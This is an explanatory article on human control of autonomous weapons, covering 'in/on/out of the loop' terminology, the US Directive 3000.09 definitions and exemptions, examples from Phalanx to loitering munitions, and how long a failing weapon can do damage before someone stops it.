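# Human Control of Autonomous Weapons: Levels of Interaction, Override, Shut-Down and Loss of Communications

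## What do "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" mean for a weapon?

An autonomous weapon is one that can pick out and attack targets without further human action once a person has activated it. The US Navy has used Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that protects ships against missiles and aircraft, since 1980, and the gun has an automatic mode for attacks too large for a human to track, as Michael Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Cheaper drones and better image recognition have since made it possible to give many more weapons this ability. Governments, soldiers and campaigners now dispute how much of an attack a person must control, and whether anyone could stop an attack that had gone wrong.

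The debate over human control of autonomous weapons mostly uses terms from control engineering, in which a human is "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. The loop is the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting that a controlled machine repeats. In *The End of the Loop*, the US Army lawyer Jason DiNapoli (2026) finds the phrase "in the loop" in a 1965 review for NASA, which sorted control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. People began to say "on the loop" as machines came to run the whole cycle themselves and humans only watched.

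### The steps of an engagement

An engagement is one use of force by a weapon against one target or group of targets. It follows a series of steps that soldiers call the kill chain. A person or machine searches an area, a sensor detects an object there, and a person or program identifies it, for example as an enemy tank. The next step is target selection, which means choosing that tank or group of tanks for attack. After the decision to attack, the weapon fires, the munition is guided to the target, and someone assesses whether the attack worked.

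Machines can do nearly all of this without the weapon counting as autonomous. Under the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, a semi-autonomous weapon may acquire, track and identify potential targets, point them out to operators, rank the targets that operators have selected, time the shot and home in on the target at the end. The operator must still select the targets.

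Assessment is missing from that list. It is hard to automate in a weapon that destroys itself on impact, because a second drone or a person has to look at the result. If the identification was wrong, this may be when someone first finds out.

### If the person does nothing

The three levels differ in how an attack depends on the operator. With a human in the loop, the weapon waits for approval, so no attack happens if the operator does nothing. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches, and the attack goes ahead unless that person stops it. With a human out of the loop, the attack goes ahead whatever the person does, because nobody can intervene in time.

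The words "in time" matter because a weapon can have a working abort command, which ends a single engagement, and still leave its operator out of the loop if the engagement lasts two seconds and the operator needs five. Human Rights Watch's 2012 definitions, which DiNapoli quotes, draw the line elsewhere. Under them, a human is out of the loop when robots select targets and deliver force "without any human input or interaction", and on the loop when an operator "can override the robots' actions". Neither definition fits a weapon well if its abort command always comes too late.

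The result also depends on which moment the test applies to. A missile that needs human approval to launch may be impossible to recall a second later. In that case, the human is in the loop for the decision to fire but out of the loop during the flight.

### The definitions in Directive 3000.09

The American definitions are similar but do not use the loop words. The Congressional Research Service (2026) records that Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the directive containing them in November 2012. The department reissued it in January 2023. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered another update within 90 days and yearly reviews.

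In the 2023 text, a semi-autonomous weapon system is one "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets by itself after someone has activated it. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous system designed to let operators step in and terminate engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", including after a malfunction.

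Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* roughly matches "in the loop" to semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" to operator-supervised ones, which leaves "out of the loop" for autonomous weapons that nobody supervises. The directive counts supervised weapons as autonomous, so in American usage "autonomous" does not imply that nobody can stop the weapon. A semi-autonomous weapon may also be impossible to stop once launched, since the category expressly includes "fire and forget" missiles, even those whose seeker finds the target only after launch. For missiles that find the target after launch, the directive relies on tactics and procedures to maximize the likelihood that only what the operator selected is in view when the seeker switches on.

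A weapon that chooses among the members of a "specific target group" is still semi-autonomous, so its classification can depend on what counts as such a group. The group must be discrete, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft or a particular flotilla, and not a general class or type of target. For example, the tanks now crossing a certain bridge would qualify, but "any tank of this model" would not.

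A Just Security article applies the definition to a case that is hard to classify. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but by the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group the commander selected or attacking any tank they find. Confining them to the original area helps somewhat, but doesn't identify which tanks belonged to the formation. The directive sets no time or distance limit that would settle the question, and a weapon could change from semi-autonomous to autonomous in mid-flight with no change in its software.

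### Finer scales

Engineers had finer divisions long before the directive. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control undersea vehicles and their manipulators remotely, and set out ten ways of dividing the work between operator and computer. The table paraphrases the version of the scale in Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, and its right-hand column translates each level into loop terms.

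| Level | What the computer does | Where this puts the human |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person decides and does everything | In the loop |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | In the loop |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | In the loop |
| 4 | Suggests one option | In the loop |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | In the loop |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | On the loop |
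| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Out of the loop, unless there is still time to abort |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Usually out of the loop |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it | Usually out of the loop |
| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the person | Out of the loop |

Half of the scale's levels count as "in the loop". An operator who finds a target in raw video and an operator who presses "approve" under a single red box can both prevent an attack by doing nothing, but the computer has already made most of the judgments for the second operator. The upper levels differ in what the operator gets to know. This hardly matters for a bullet, but if a munition needs three minutes to reach its target, a prompt report at level 7 may leave time for an abort, which puts the human back on the loop. At level 9, the operator may never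 learn that there was an attack to abort.

A single number describes a whole weapon only crudely. Parasuraman and colleagues divided automation into four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out), each of which can range from fully manual to fully automatic. In an engagement, search and detection acquire information, identification analyses it, target selection and the decision to attack make up the choice of action, and firing and guidance carry it out. Rating each function separately gives a weapon a profile. A drone that scans, recognises vehicles and steers itself but waits for permission to attack has high automation in three functions and low automation in selecting an action. The profile also shows what is left for the person, which matters because automation, in the words of the paper's abstract, "does not merely supplant but changes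 human activity". Operators who no longer search for targets, for example, spend their time checking a program's findings.

Looking at functions separately also raises the question of what counts as the weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software which fuses sensor feeds, selects targets and assigns drones to them can meet the directive's test by itself, even if each drone only flies where the software sends it. Its proposed definition would cover any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it sits in a munition or commands one. That seems right given the directive's functional wording, and inspecting the drone alone would miss the software that selected the target.

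Noel Sharkey, in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, adapted this engineering tradition to weapons and added a verdict on each level. Sharkey chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns for limits on such weapons. The five levels run as follows:

1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. A program offers a list of targets, and a person chooses among them.
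3. A program selects a target, and a person must approve the attack.
4. A program selects a target, and a person has a limited time to veto.
5. A program selects a target and attacks without any person's involvement.

Sharkey considers level 1 ideal and level 2 acceptable if the operator has enough time and attention to deliberate. The other levels are unacceptable, level 4 partly because a short veto period leaves no time for doubt. At level 3 the human is in the loop by any definition, but Sharkey still rejects it because people come to trust a computed answer and stop looking for evidence against it. The line between acceptable and unacceptable control therefore falls within "in the loop", and the three-way division doesn't show it.

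The verdicts can also be challenged as too strict. Taken literally, they would rule out Phalanx in its automatic mode, which Horowitz describes as safe over decades of use, including recent use against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea. Sharkey's argument concerns targets whose legitimacy takes thought to establish, and an object flying at a warship at several hundred metres a second is easier to judge than most targets.

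### One munition at three levels

A loitering munition is a flying weapon that waits over an area and then dives on a target, destroying itself. Suppose a brigade sends one over a valley where enemy armour is moving. The munition has a camera, a data link and software that recognises armoured vehicles.

With a human in the loop, the munition circles until its software finds a match, then sends the operator a picture and keeps circling. The operator compares the picture with the briefing, looks for civilians or friendly troops nearby, and approves or refuses the attack. If the operator does nothing, the munition keeps circling until its fuel or battery runs low. After approving, the operator may have no further control. Just Security reports that earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could pursue a selected target even after losing the data connection. The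 Ukrainian quadcopters that struck Russian airfields in Operation Spiderweb in June 2025 could also keep flying without a signal towards targets that operators had chosen on their screens. Both weapons count as semi-autonomous under the directive's test, although an operator who changed their mind after the link dropped could not have stopped them.

With a human on the loop, the same munition finds the same vehicle, shows the operator the picture and starts a countdown of, say, 20 seconds. It dives when the countdown ends unless the operator stops it. To do that, the operator has to notice the picture, find a reason not to attack and give the command in time. If the operator is unsure and does nothing, the attack goes ahead, whereas with a human in the loop it would not.

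With a human out of the loop, the operator's work ends at launch. Before launch, the operator or a planner sets the search area, when the search must end and which kinds of vehicle count as targets. The munition then flies with its radio silent and attacks the first match. If someone learns during the flight that a column of refugees has entered the search area with an abandoned armoured carrier among them, they cannot call the munition back.

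The airframe, camera and warhead are the same in all three cases. The only difference between "in the loop" and "on the loop" is whether the software holds fire or attacks when the operator doesn't respond. A weapon can be switched from one to the other in moments. The operator of a Phalanx, for example, ordinarily controls the gun directly but switches it to automatic when too many threats arrive at once.

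Orders also change the level of human control, though less reliably than settings do. A commander might leave the munition in its countdown mode and order the crew to cancel every attack they have not positively confirmed. This works much like having a human in the loop while the crew is alert, but if the crew is asleep or the link fails, the munition attacks. Orders can also weaken control. If operators of a weapon that waits for permission are told to approve whatever the software flags, they do little more than delay the attack.

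A weapon may therefore be able to do more than its users allow. Anduril, an American defence company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an "operator on the loop", and according to Just Security they can carry out the whole mission cycle by themselves. In a 2023 interview, however, the company's chief executive said that an operator makes the final call on whether to engage, which puts the human in the loop. For purposes of approval, the Department of Defense's directive treats a system with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes as an autonomous weapon, even if its users restrict it to the semi-autonomous mode. The directive also forbids commanders to use or modify a weapon in ways that would need senior approval it has not received. This is sensible, because a restriction that exists only in orders can be lifted overnight without any visible change to the weapon.

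It also makes past attacks hard to classify. The Turkish company STM says that a human operator carries out its Kargu-2 drone's precision strikes. A 2021 United Nations report described the drone's use in Libya against supply convoys and retreating fighters, without a data connection between operator and munition, and some analysts concluded that it had been fully autonomous. STM disputes this. Examining the drone could show at most that it was able to attack autonomously, and the public record does not settle which mode the crew chose on the day.

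Some of the disagreement about whether fully autonomous weapons are already in use comes from differing definitions. Just Security cites Ukrainian intelligence for the claim that Russia's V2U, a loitering munition deployed in February 2025, is autonomous, and reports that it can select and attack targets without an operator. CSIS writes that nobody has yet fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy" and that Russia has come closest, with the V2U, although the same analysis later says that Russia is fielding fully autonomous systems. To meet the "end-to-end" standard, a drone must receive a goal, plan its own route, navigate without satellite positioning, find the target and choose how to strike it. Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon need only be able to select and engage targets by itself to count as autonomous. Israel's Harpy, a drone that detects and destroys enemy radars, has arguably met that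 definition since the early 1990s.

### What the loop leaves out

The loop terms don't describe how large an area a weapon searches, for how long, or what it may attack. The munition over the valley is "out of the loop" whether it searches one square kilometre for ten minutes or a hundred square kilometres for five hours. Measured as area multiplied by time, the longer mission gives it 3,000 times as much opportunity to meet something it mistakes for a target. A planner who restricts such a munition to radar vehicles, or to a stretch of open sea, does more to prevent a wrong attack than many operators with a veto button. Directive 3000.09, by contrast, requires weapons to complete engagements within a time and an area that match the commander's and operator's intentions, and otherwise to break off or request further input.

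Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive for 2023, would drop the loop terms because they suggest continuous oversight during an attack, which many conventional weapons have never had. He gives the example of a future air-to-air missile with image recognition, fired where communications do not work. A commander authorises the use of force and a pilot launches the missile, but nobody can override it after that, much as with a radar-guided missile today. The directive does not contain the words "human in the loop", and Horowitz says the drafters left them out on purpose. Officials still describe a human in the loop as a requirement. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against small drones, told reporters that "we don't have the authority to have a human out of the loop".

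DiNapoli makes the same recommendation on different grounds. Whether a human is in or on the loop depends on which process the loop describes. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, and on the loop if it is keeping a distance from the car ahead. The same ambiguity applies to a fighter pilot who "calls plays" for an accompanying uncrewed aircraft. Some would place that pilot on the loop, while Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, considers a human who only gives the initial order to be out of it. The phrase "in the loop" also sets no standard for the quality of the human's contribution, so it covers even a bored operator who approves everything.

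Two other phrases are meant to supply such a standard, but neither has an agreed definition. Campaigners use "meaningful human control". In Sharkey's version, a commander or operator must understand the situation at the target when starting a specific attack, take an active part in the attack with time to deliberate, and be able to react to changes and quickly suspend or abort it. The directive uses "appropriate levels of human judgment", which requires that commanders and operators be able to make an informed decision about the use of force. The amount of human involvement can vary by weapon, task and surroundings.

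Horowitz reports that the US government has consistently opposed "meaningful human control" because it implies a level of supervision that many existing precision-guided weapons do not meet. DiNapoli argues that the Pentagon already applies such a standard, though in a disjointed way, and should adopt it openly. The choice of phrase affects whether the munition over the valley would be acceptable. It fails Sharkey's conditions if it is launched with its radio silent, because nobody can suspend the attack. It could still pass senior review under the directive if tests showed that it reliably recognises enemy armour and its commander had good grounds to expect nothing else in that square kilometre for those ten minutes.

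## How does human control vary with the environment and the weapon's role?

In its automatic mode, Phalanx fires without human approval. The Super aEgis II, a South Korean sentry gun that guards air bases and other sites, cannot shoot until its operator enters a password. It is three decades newer than Phalanx, and its maker designed it to run a whole engagement by itself. But prospective buyers feared mistakes and asked for safeguards, according to *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

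The amount of human control over a weapon depends mostly on how many seconds there are to decide, how likely civilians are to be nearby, whether the target is an object or a person, whether the weapon stays in one place or roams, whether it can keep a link to its operator, and whether anyone can recall it.

### How each variable acts

Militaries usually take people out of the decision to fire because there is too little time. Suppose a ship's radar picks up a missile 15 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, it arrives in 50 seconds, which may be enough for an alert crew to identify it and approve a shot. At 900 metres a second, it arrives in about 17 seconds. If ten of the slower missiles arrive together, an operator who deals with them one by one has five seconds for each. This is a saturation attack, in which there are more threats than the defender can handle at once.

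A defender has to react at the attacker's pace, but the user of an offensive weapon can often choose how fast to act. Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, argues that designers should slow autonomous weapons to a speed at which people can still reason and apply the law. Slowing down would not help a ship under missile attack. It is more practical for a drone that can circle while its operator thinks, unless the target is about to disappear, such as a mobile missile launcher that drives off after firing.

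When civilians are present, a mistaken shot does more harm and the right target is harder to identify. The naval gun Phalanx has a land version, Centurion C-RAM, which shoots down incoming projectiles. The naval version can also engage surface craft such as fast attack boats, but the land version cannot engage surface targets. SIPRI attributes this difference mainly to the greater risk on land of hitting the wrong target.

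Objects are easier for a machine to target than people are. An incoming missile has a speed and flight path that few harmless things share, and its status as a target does not change in flight. Whether a soldier may lawfully be attacked can change in a moment, for example if the soldier surrenders or is wounded, and a civilian may look much like a fighter. *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), from the International Committee of the Red Cross, found that autonomous weapons then in use generally attacked objects, and that none directly attacked people without human authorisation. The 2021 UN report on Libya cast some doubt on the finding about people.

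A weapon that roams may encounter things its users have never seen, while a gun fixed to a deck can only shoot at what comes within its range. The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS) was an American munition built to hunt mobile missile launchers. It could fly about 110 kilometres and then search some 160 square kilometres for anything that matched its library of targets. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it. Pentagon leaders thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially as the search grew wider or longer, according to *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), written by former deputy defense secretary Robert Work for CNAS, a Washington think tank.

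A data link would have let an operator check what LOCAAS had found, but it would also have made the weapon more expensive and given the enemy something new to attack. Links are easiest to maintain when the operator is next to the weapon, as on a ship or in a tank. Aircraft depend on radio, which an enemy can jam. Radio hardly penetrates seawater, so a submerged weapon has to operate mostly without communication.

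An operator with a working link can call off a circling drone after launch. If a weapon cannot be recalled, as with a bullet, people can control it only before firing, by choosing the place, the time and the kind of target.

Strict limits on one variable can partly make up for a lack of control over another, but how far is disputed. The ICRC considers supervision, with the ability to intervene and deactivate the weapon, an "absolute minimum", and adds that it works only if the operator understands the situation and has enough time and a means to stop the weapon. CNAS calls such a blanket rule "neither realistic nor desirable". Its example is the CBU-105, a guided dispenser that releases 40 submunitions over a group of armoured vehicles. Each submunition picks a vehicle and attacks within seconds, so supervising them all would take 40 operators. Work fears that commanders under such a rule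 would turn to unguided weapons, which miss more often and which nobody can stop either.

The example is convincing for engagements that last seconds, against a group that a person has just chosen. It is less convincing for a weapon that searches for hours, because a supervisor would have time to act and the situation on the ground has more time to change. The Pentagon's own decision on LOCAAS is consistent with this distinction.

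### Weapons by role

The table shows how each type of weapon usually works. Little information about operating rules is public, and much of it dates from 2016 to 2021.

| Role and example | Environment | What the person does | Time available | How someone can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close-in ship gun (Phalanx) | Sea | Turns on the automatic mode and watches | Seconds | Halt the gun; rounds already fired are beyond recall |
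| Area air defence (Patriot, Aegis, Iron Dome) | Airspace over cities, bases and fleets | Approves each launch, or supervises automatic fire | Seconds to minutes | Refuse the launch, abort the attack or leave automatic mode |
| Vehicle active protection (Trophy) | Land battlefields, including towns | Switches the system on | Usually under a second | Shut it down from inside the vehicle, but not in time to stop an interception under way |
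| Anti-radar loitering munition (Harpy) | Airspace over enemy territory | Decides on the launch | Ample before launch; hours of flight follow without a further decision | Public accounts conflict on control after launch |
| Operator-confirmed loitering munition (Switchblade 600, Altius) | Land battlefields | Steers or supervises the flight and approves the attack | Often minutes, then seconds in the final dive | Withhold approval or break off before the dive |
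| Sentry gun (Super aEgis II) | Borders and perimeters | Unlocks the gun and gives the order to fire | Often minutes | Withhold the order |
| Undersea mine (CAPTOR) | Deep water | Places and activates the mine | Ample before activation, none at the attack | No human oversight after activation |

Phalanx identifies threats using simple rules. Its computer checks whether an object is approaching, whether its predicted path ends at the ship and how fast it is moving. Objects outside a set speed range do not count as targets, and the crew can adjust the limits by hand. Much of the human control over Phalanx therefore lies in its settings. Setting the minimum speed too high excludes slow threats, while setting it too low allows more harmless aircraft to qualify as targets.

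Area defences work at longer range, which gives their crews more time but also means they detect more traffic that poses no threat. Iron Dome, Israel's defence against rockets, predicts where a rocket will land and whether it warrants an interceptor. The time available can still be short. SIPRI gives six seconds from detection to launch for Rapier, which was then Britain's main air-defence system.

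Active protection systems, which shoot down rockets and missiles fired at armoured vehicles, leave no time for a human to approve each interception. All 17 models in SIPRI's survey were designed to run the entire engagement by themselves. A system that takes 300 milliseconds to react can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the shooter is at least 400 metres away. To stop one fired from 10 metres, a system must react in about half a millisecond. The crew instead decides when to switch the system on. That decision depends largely on who is near the vehicle, because many systems use explosive rounds that can injure bystanders and friendly infantry. This risk was one reason the United States had not fielded any as of 2017.

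Harpy and Switchblade are both loitering munitions, but their users control them differently. Saxon describes the launch as the last human decision in a Harpy mission. The manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries, told Saxon in 2015 that there was "always a man-in-the-loop" when its systems acquired targets, and that the loitering mode did not exist in current systems. But its promotional material described Harpy as loitering for many hours while autonomously detecting and attacking radars. Just Security notes that operators flew earlier versions of Switchblade 600 for most of the mission and gave up control only in the final dive.

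The nature of the target probably explains much of this difference. Harpy homes in on radar emissions, which a machine can match against a stored signature. A vehicle seen through a camera is more ambiguous, and a person looking at the image can help identify it. But a radar signal identifies only the transmitter, not whether civilians are nearby. If the radar is on the roof of a civilian building, Harpy has no operator who could notice.

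Sentry guns give operators far more time to decide than active protection systems do. The Super aEgis II can reportedly detect a person three kilometres away in daylight. Someone walking from there would take more than half an hour to reach the gun, which gives an operator ample time to look, call out a warning and wait for an answer. The gun's sensors rely mainly on heat and movement and cannot distinguish a soldier from a civilian. There is therefore little military reason to leave the decision to a machine, though a sudden rush by many attackers would be a harder case.

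The sources disagree about how such guns have been used. Saxon writes that South Korea and Israel have deployed autonomous weapons on their borders that detect infiltrators and respond with lethal force. SIPRI reports that South Korea never deployed its guns in the demilitarized zone, where the 1953 armistice forbids them, and that Israel's Sentry Tech only alerts an operator, who then takes over. SIPRI's account is more convincing because it describes the modes of each gun.

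Underwater weapons began to control the final stage of an attack early in the history of autonomous weapons. The first mass-produced American weapon to do so was an acoustic homing torpedo, nicknamed Fido, which entered combat against German submarines in May 1943. CAPTOR, fielded in 1979, automated more of the engagement. It was a torpedo in a capsule anchored to the seabed, with a sonar that listened for hostile submarines and ignored surface ships. Once active, it could detect, classify and attack a submarine without human supervision.

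CAPTOR had no supervisor and no practical means of recall, yet CNAS rates its risk of an unintended engagement as extremely low. It stayed in one place and attacked a single class of object, there were no civilian objects in the deep water around it, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. The argument is good, but it depends on those facts staying true. A neutral country's submarine would not have known where the mines were. An armed undersea vehicle would lack CAPTOR's main safeguard, which was staying in one place, and would still have trouble receiving an order to stop. It would have to surface or trail an antenna to receive one by radio, and sound carries messages through water only slowly.

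### Selectable modes

Air-defence fire-control systems generally have two modes, one with a human in the loop and an automatic mode with a human on the loop. A commander decides whether to activate the system and oversees its operation. The choice of mode depends on the number of incoming threats, their speed and what else is in the sky. According to SIPRI, the mode used for Patriot and Iron Dome varies with the nature and imminence of the threat. Aegis, the combat system of many American warships, can be used for attack as well as defence, but its crews reserve the fully automatic mode for defending the ship against anti-ship cruise missiles. Close-in guns probably use the supervised automatic mode by default because they are the last line of defence.

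Crews can also quickly return Patriot and Aegis to human control, which CNAS considers especially important when friendly aircraft are flying in the defended airspace. A crew that approves each launch is less likely to shoot down a returning pilot, but it fires more slowly, so a large raid is more likely to overwhelm it.

Commanders usually have to decide whether to use automatic mode before an attack begins. If a missile will arrive in 17 seconds, the crew cannot spend ten of them debating whether to switch. The commander therefore has to predict the threat, and may leave automatic mode on for hours to guard against one that lasts less than a minute. During those hours, the computer applies its rules to everything that flies past.

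Crews can restrict the automatic mode without switching it off. They load the flight paths of civil and friendly aircraft into the system and mark out zones where it is safe to fire. An operator can then let the system engage missiles coming from the sea while airliners pass on the landward side. This works only if the flight data are correct and the aircraft keep to their routes.

The Super aEgis II has a third mode, in which nobody supervises the gun in real time. According to its maker, DODAAM, all users at the time of SIPRI's survey had set the gun to require human approval. The users chose this setting and could presumably change it.

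### Defences that skip senior review

American policy treats some of these uses as routine. Under the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, an autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sit on both panels, with a different under secretary joining them for each. The Department of Defense exempts four uses:

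- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend an installation with personnel, or a platform with people aboard, against time-critical or saturation attacks, and that attack only materiel targets
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that protect deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, again only against materiel targets
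- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel targets, which can include electronic jamming

A weapon exempt from senior review must still undergo testing and legal review. Officials must also record why the exemption applies, before formal development and again before fielding.

The directive does not explain why it exempts defensive weapons, but the exemption's conditions closely match the variables. Human approval may come too late to stop a time-critical attack. A local defence covers a limited area. If the weapon is restricted to materiel targets, it does not have to determine whether a person may be attacked, and the supervisor can stop it if something goes wrong. Experience probably mattered too, since Phalanx, Patriot and Aegis had been in service for decades when the Pentagon wrote its first policy in 2012. Reviewing each similar weapon would have taken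 up senior officials' time on a familiar question.

The 2012 text let supervised weapons defend crewed platforms and installations "with the exception of selecting humans as targets", while the 2023 text limits them to "materiel targets". Under both versions, a sentry gun that selects people by itself, even under supervision, falls outside the exemption and has to go through senior review, but is not banned outright.

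The new wording is arguably tighter, since it states what the weapon may attack rather than only what it may not. However, it does not protect people inside a target. Crewed aircraft and attack boats are materiel in ordinary military usage, so a supervised system that never needed senior review may select one and kill everyone aboard. The Department of Defense left the same gap in 2012, when it excluded only the selection of humans themselves as targets.

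In other respects the 2023 text is looser. In 2012, the exemption covered defences on board a crewed platform and the static defence of crewed installations. It now also covers networked defence, in which the weapon may be some distance from the base or ship it protects, and the defence of uncrewed vehicles. For uncrewed vehicles, the text does not require the attack to be time-critical or the defence to be local. This is hard to reconcile with the case for the original exemption, which was strongest when a slow decision could get a crew killed. The military argument is that an undefended drone or uncrewed boat is easy to destroy and may be too far away for anyone to defend it manually.

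These exemptions may already have changed. The update that the White House ordered in June 2026 was due by the end of September.

### Is the sea easy and the city hard?

People often say that a machine can defend a ship more easily than it can fight in a city, and even groups that campaign for new limits on autonomous weapons partly agree. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, observes that early air-defence systems such as Phalanx and its Dutch counterpart Goalkeeper raised far fewer legal and ethical concerns than later weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022) notes that the intended target is easier to identify in simple surroundings, with uniform terrain and few other objects. Ground vehicles have had mixed success because their surroundings are more complex, and in 2022 they still needed a person to steer them remotely.

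The military case for automatic fire is strongest at sea. An essay in War on the Rocks, an American security-policy site, gives ship self-defence as an example of a task that a system performs worse with a human in the loop. A sailor who must approve every shot at a fast missile may delay the response and add little else.

The claim holds when a warship is far from shore, nothing else is flying nearby, and the incoming object is fast and low. It fails when other traffic appears. Suppose a defence system mistakes one in 10,000 harmless aircraft for a threat. If 20 aircraft pass the ship each day, the system makes this mistake about once every 500 days. If the ship stays at sea with the same software and crew but moves close to an air route with 2,000 aircraft a day, the mistake happens about once every five days.

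Air-defence systems have shot down airliners and hit friendly forces, even though they are defensive weapons aimed at objects, the combination that is supposed to be safe. The USS Vincennes was near a commercial airway when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. Its Aegis system had tracked the aircraft correctly but the crew misjudged it, so the disaster is evidence of a difficult environment rather than failed automation. Drone Wars UK's *Meaning-less human control* (2021) describes a study of 28 air-defence systems by Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts. The study also covers the airliners shot down over Ukraine in 2014 and Iran in 2020, and two cases in 2003 in which Patriot units hit friendly forces.

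Electronic "identification, friend or foe" equipment sends a coded signal to an aircraft and checks for the correct reply, but in practice it can confirm only that an aircraft is friendly. A missing reply might mean an enemy, an airliner or a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. Most close-in guns lack this equipment and rely on speed and flight path instead.

Decoys cause trouble in any environment. If a gun selects targets by speed and direction, an enemy can send a cheap decoy that matches both. At sea, this usually wastes ammunition, which endangers the ship but not bystanders. An offensive weapon can put bystanders at risk. The American Tomahawk anti-ship missile of the 1980s flew towards an estimated position and, if it found no target there, searched the area the enemy ship could have reached in the meantime. It might have met a merchant vessel first. The Navy never used the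 missile in combat.

Some weapons can operate in cities without much difficulty. Iron Dome can protect a city because its targets are in the air above it, where few other objects look like a rocket on a ballistic path. Israel used Trophy on its tanks during the 2014 war in Gaza, and SIPRI cites reports that it caused no civilian casualties. Those reports cover only one conflict and one user, but they are modest evidence that a fully automatic weapon can be used in a crowded place without harming civilians.

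The number of harmless things that resemble the target, and their distance from it, are a better guide to the level of human control than whether the weapon is at sea or in a city. A rocket over a city resembles very little else, but an armed person in a street resembles many other people, and a small attack boat in coastal waters may resemble a fishing boat.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Small drones have brought air defence to places where it used to be rare. Unauthorised drones have appeared in growing numbers over American bases and other sensitive sites, which may be close to civil aircraft and homes. The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told senior officials in a memo dated November 5, 2026 to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). They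 must report each case to the task force that coordinates the Pentagon's counter-drone work.

The memo is about how quickly units can buy and use such weapons, and it keeps legal reviews, but it could still affect human control indirectly. For example, an official who wants more testing near an airport may now have to put their name to a recorded delay. Hegseth argues that waiting is dangerous too, and a base that cannot shoot down an attacking drone is indeed worse off. But automatic fire is least safe over bases at home, where much of what flies past is harmless.

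Interceptor drones, which ram an attacking drone or explode beside it, also weaken the usual argument for automatic defence, that people have too little time to decide. A propeller-driven drone flying at 50 metres a second takes five minutes to cover 15 kilometres, while a fast missile takes 17 seconds. That often leaves time for a person to check an image and approve the interception, and the operator can still call off the interceptor in flight if the link holds. Saturation is a better argument for autonomy here, because fifty drones attacking at once could overwhelm a small crew even at that speed.

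It is less clear how the 2023 directive would classify them. A supervised interceptor that attacks only drones and defends a base against a mass raid fits the exemption, and the networked-defence clause allows it to launch from elsewhere. If the interceptor pursued a single slow drone many kilometres from the base, officials would have to decide whether the attack was still "time-critical" and the defence still "local", terms the directive does not define.

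Just Security lists Project Whiplash, an American effort to build autonomous armed jet skis, among the projects that could eventually produce fully autonomous weapons. Under the 2023 text, a supervised gun that automatically protects such a jet ski from approaching boats would not need senior review, but the same gun would need it if its users wanted it to go out and hunt boats by itself.

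## How much damage can a weapon do before someone stops it?

Even a well-supervised weapon will sometimes attack something its users did not mean to attack. The harm then depends on how dangerous the weapon is and how long it keeps attacking. Paul Scharre's CNAS study *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) combines these factors as damage potential, the harm a failing weapon could do before a person corrects it or it stops by itself. Scharre set legal and moral questions aside and considered only rare failures of weapons that work properly under most conditions.

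### Hazard and time

Inherent hazard is the harm that could follow if a system does its task wrongly. It depends on the task and the surroundings. A weapon armed with 2,000-pound bombs is more hazardous than one armed with a taser, and a weapon that targets people is more hazardous to civilians than one that targets only radars. The hazard also depends on the political situation. An armed drone on patrol during a crisis could start a war by destroying a single genuine enemy radar that nobody wanted to attack yet.

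The other part of damage potential is the time from failure to correction, and the three levels of human control differ mainly in this time. An operator in the loop can refuse the next engagement, while a weapon with a human on the loop keeps attacking until the supervisor realizes that something is wrong. With a human out of the loop, the weapon stops only when it runs out of targets, ammunition, fuel or permitted time.

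Scharre compares four radar-hunting weapons that could all use the same seeker and recognition software. If the software mistook friendly radars for enemy ones, HARM, an American missile that crews fire at a known or likely radar, could attack a friendly radar only if one came into view during its flight of about four and a half minutes. The loitering munition Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours, over 30 times as long, but also has just one warhead. A drone that carries several missiles and asks permission to fire each one might make one wrong attack before its operator refuses the rest. Without a human in the loop, the same drone could fire all its missiles at friendly radars during a flight of 8 to 24 hours.

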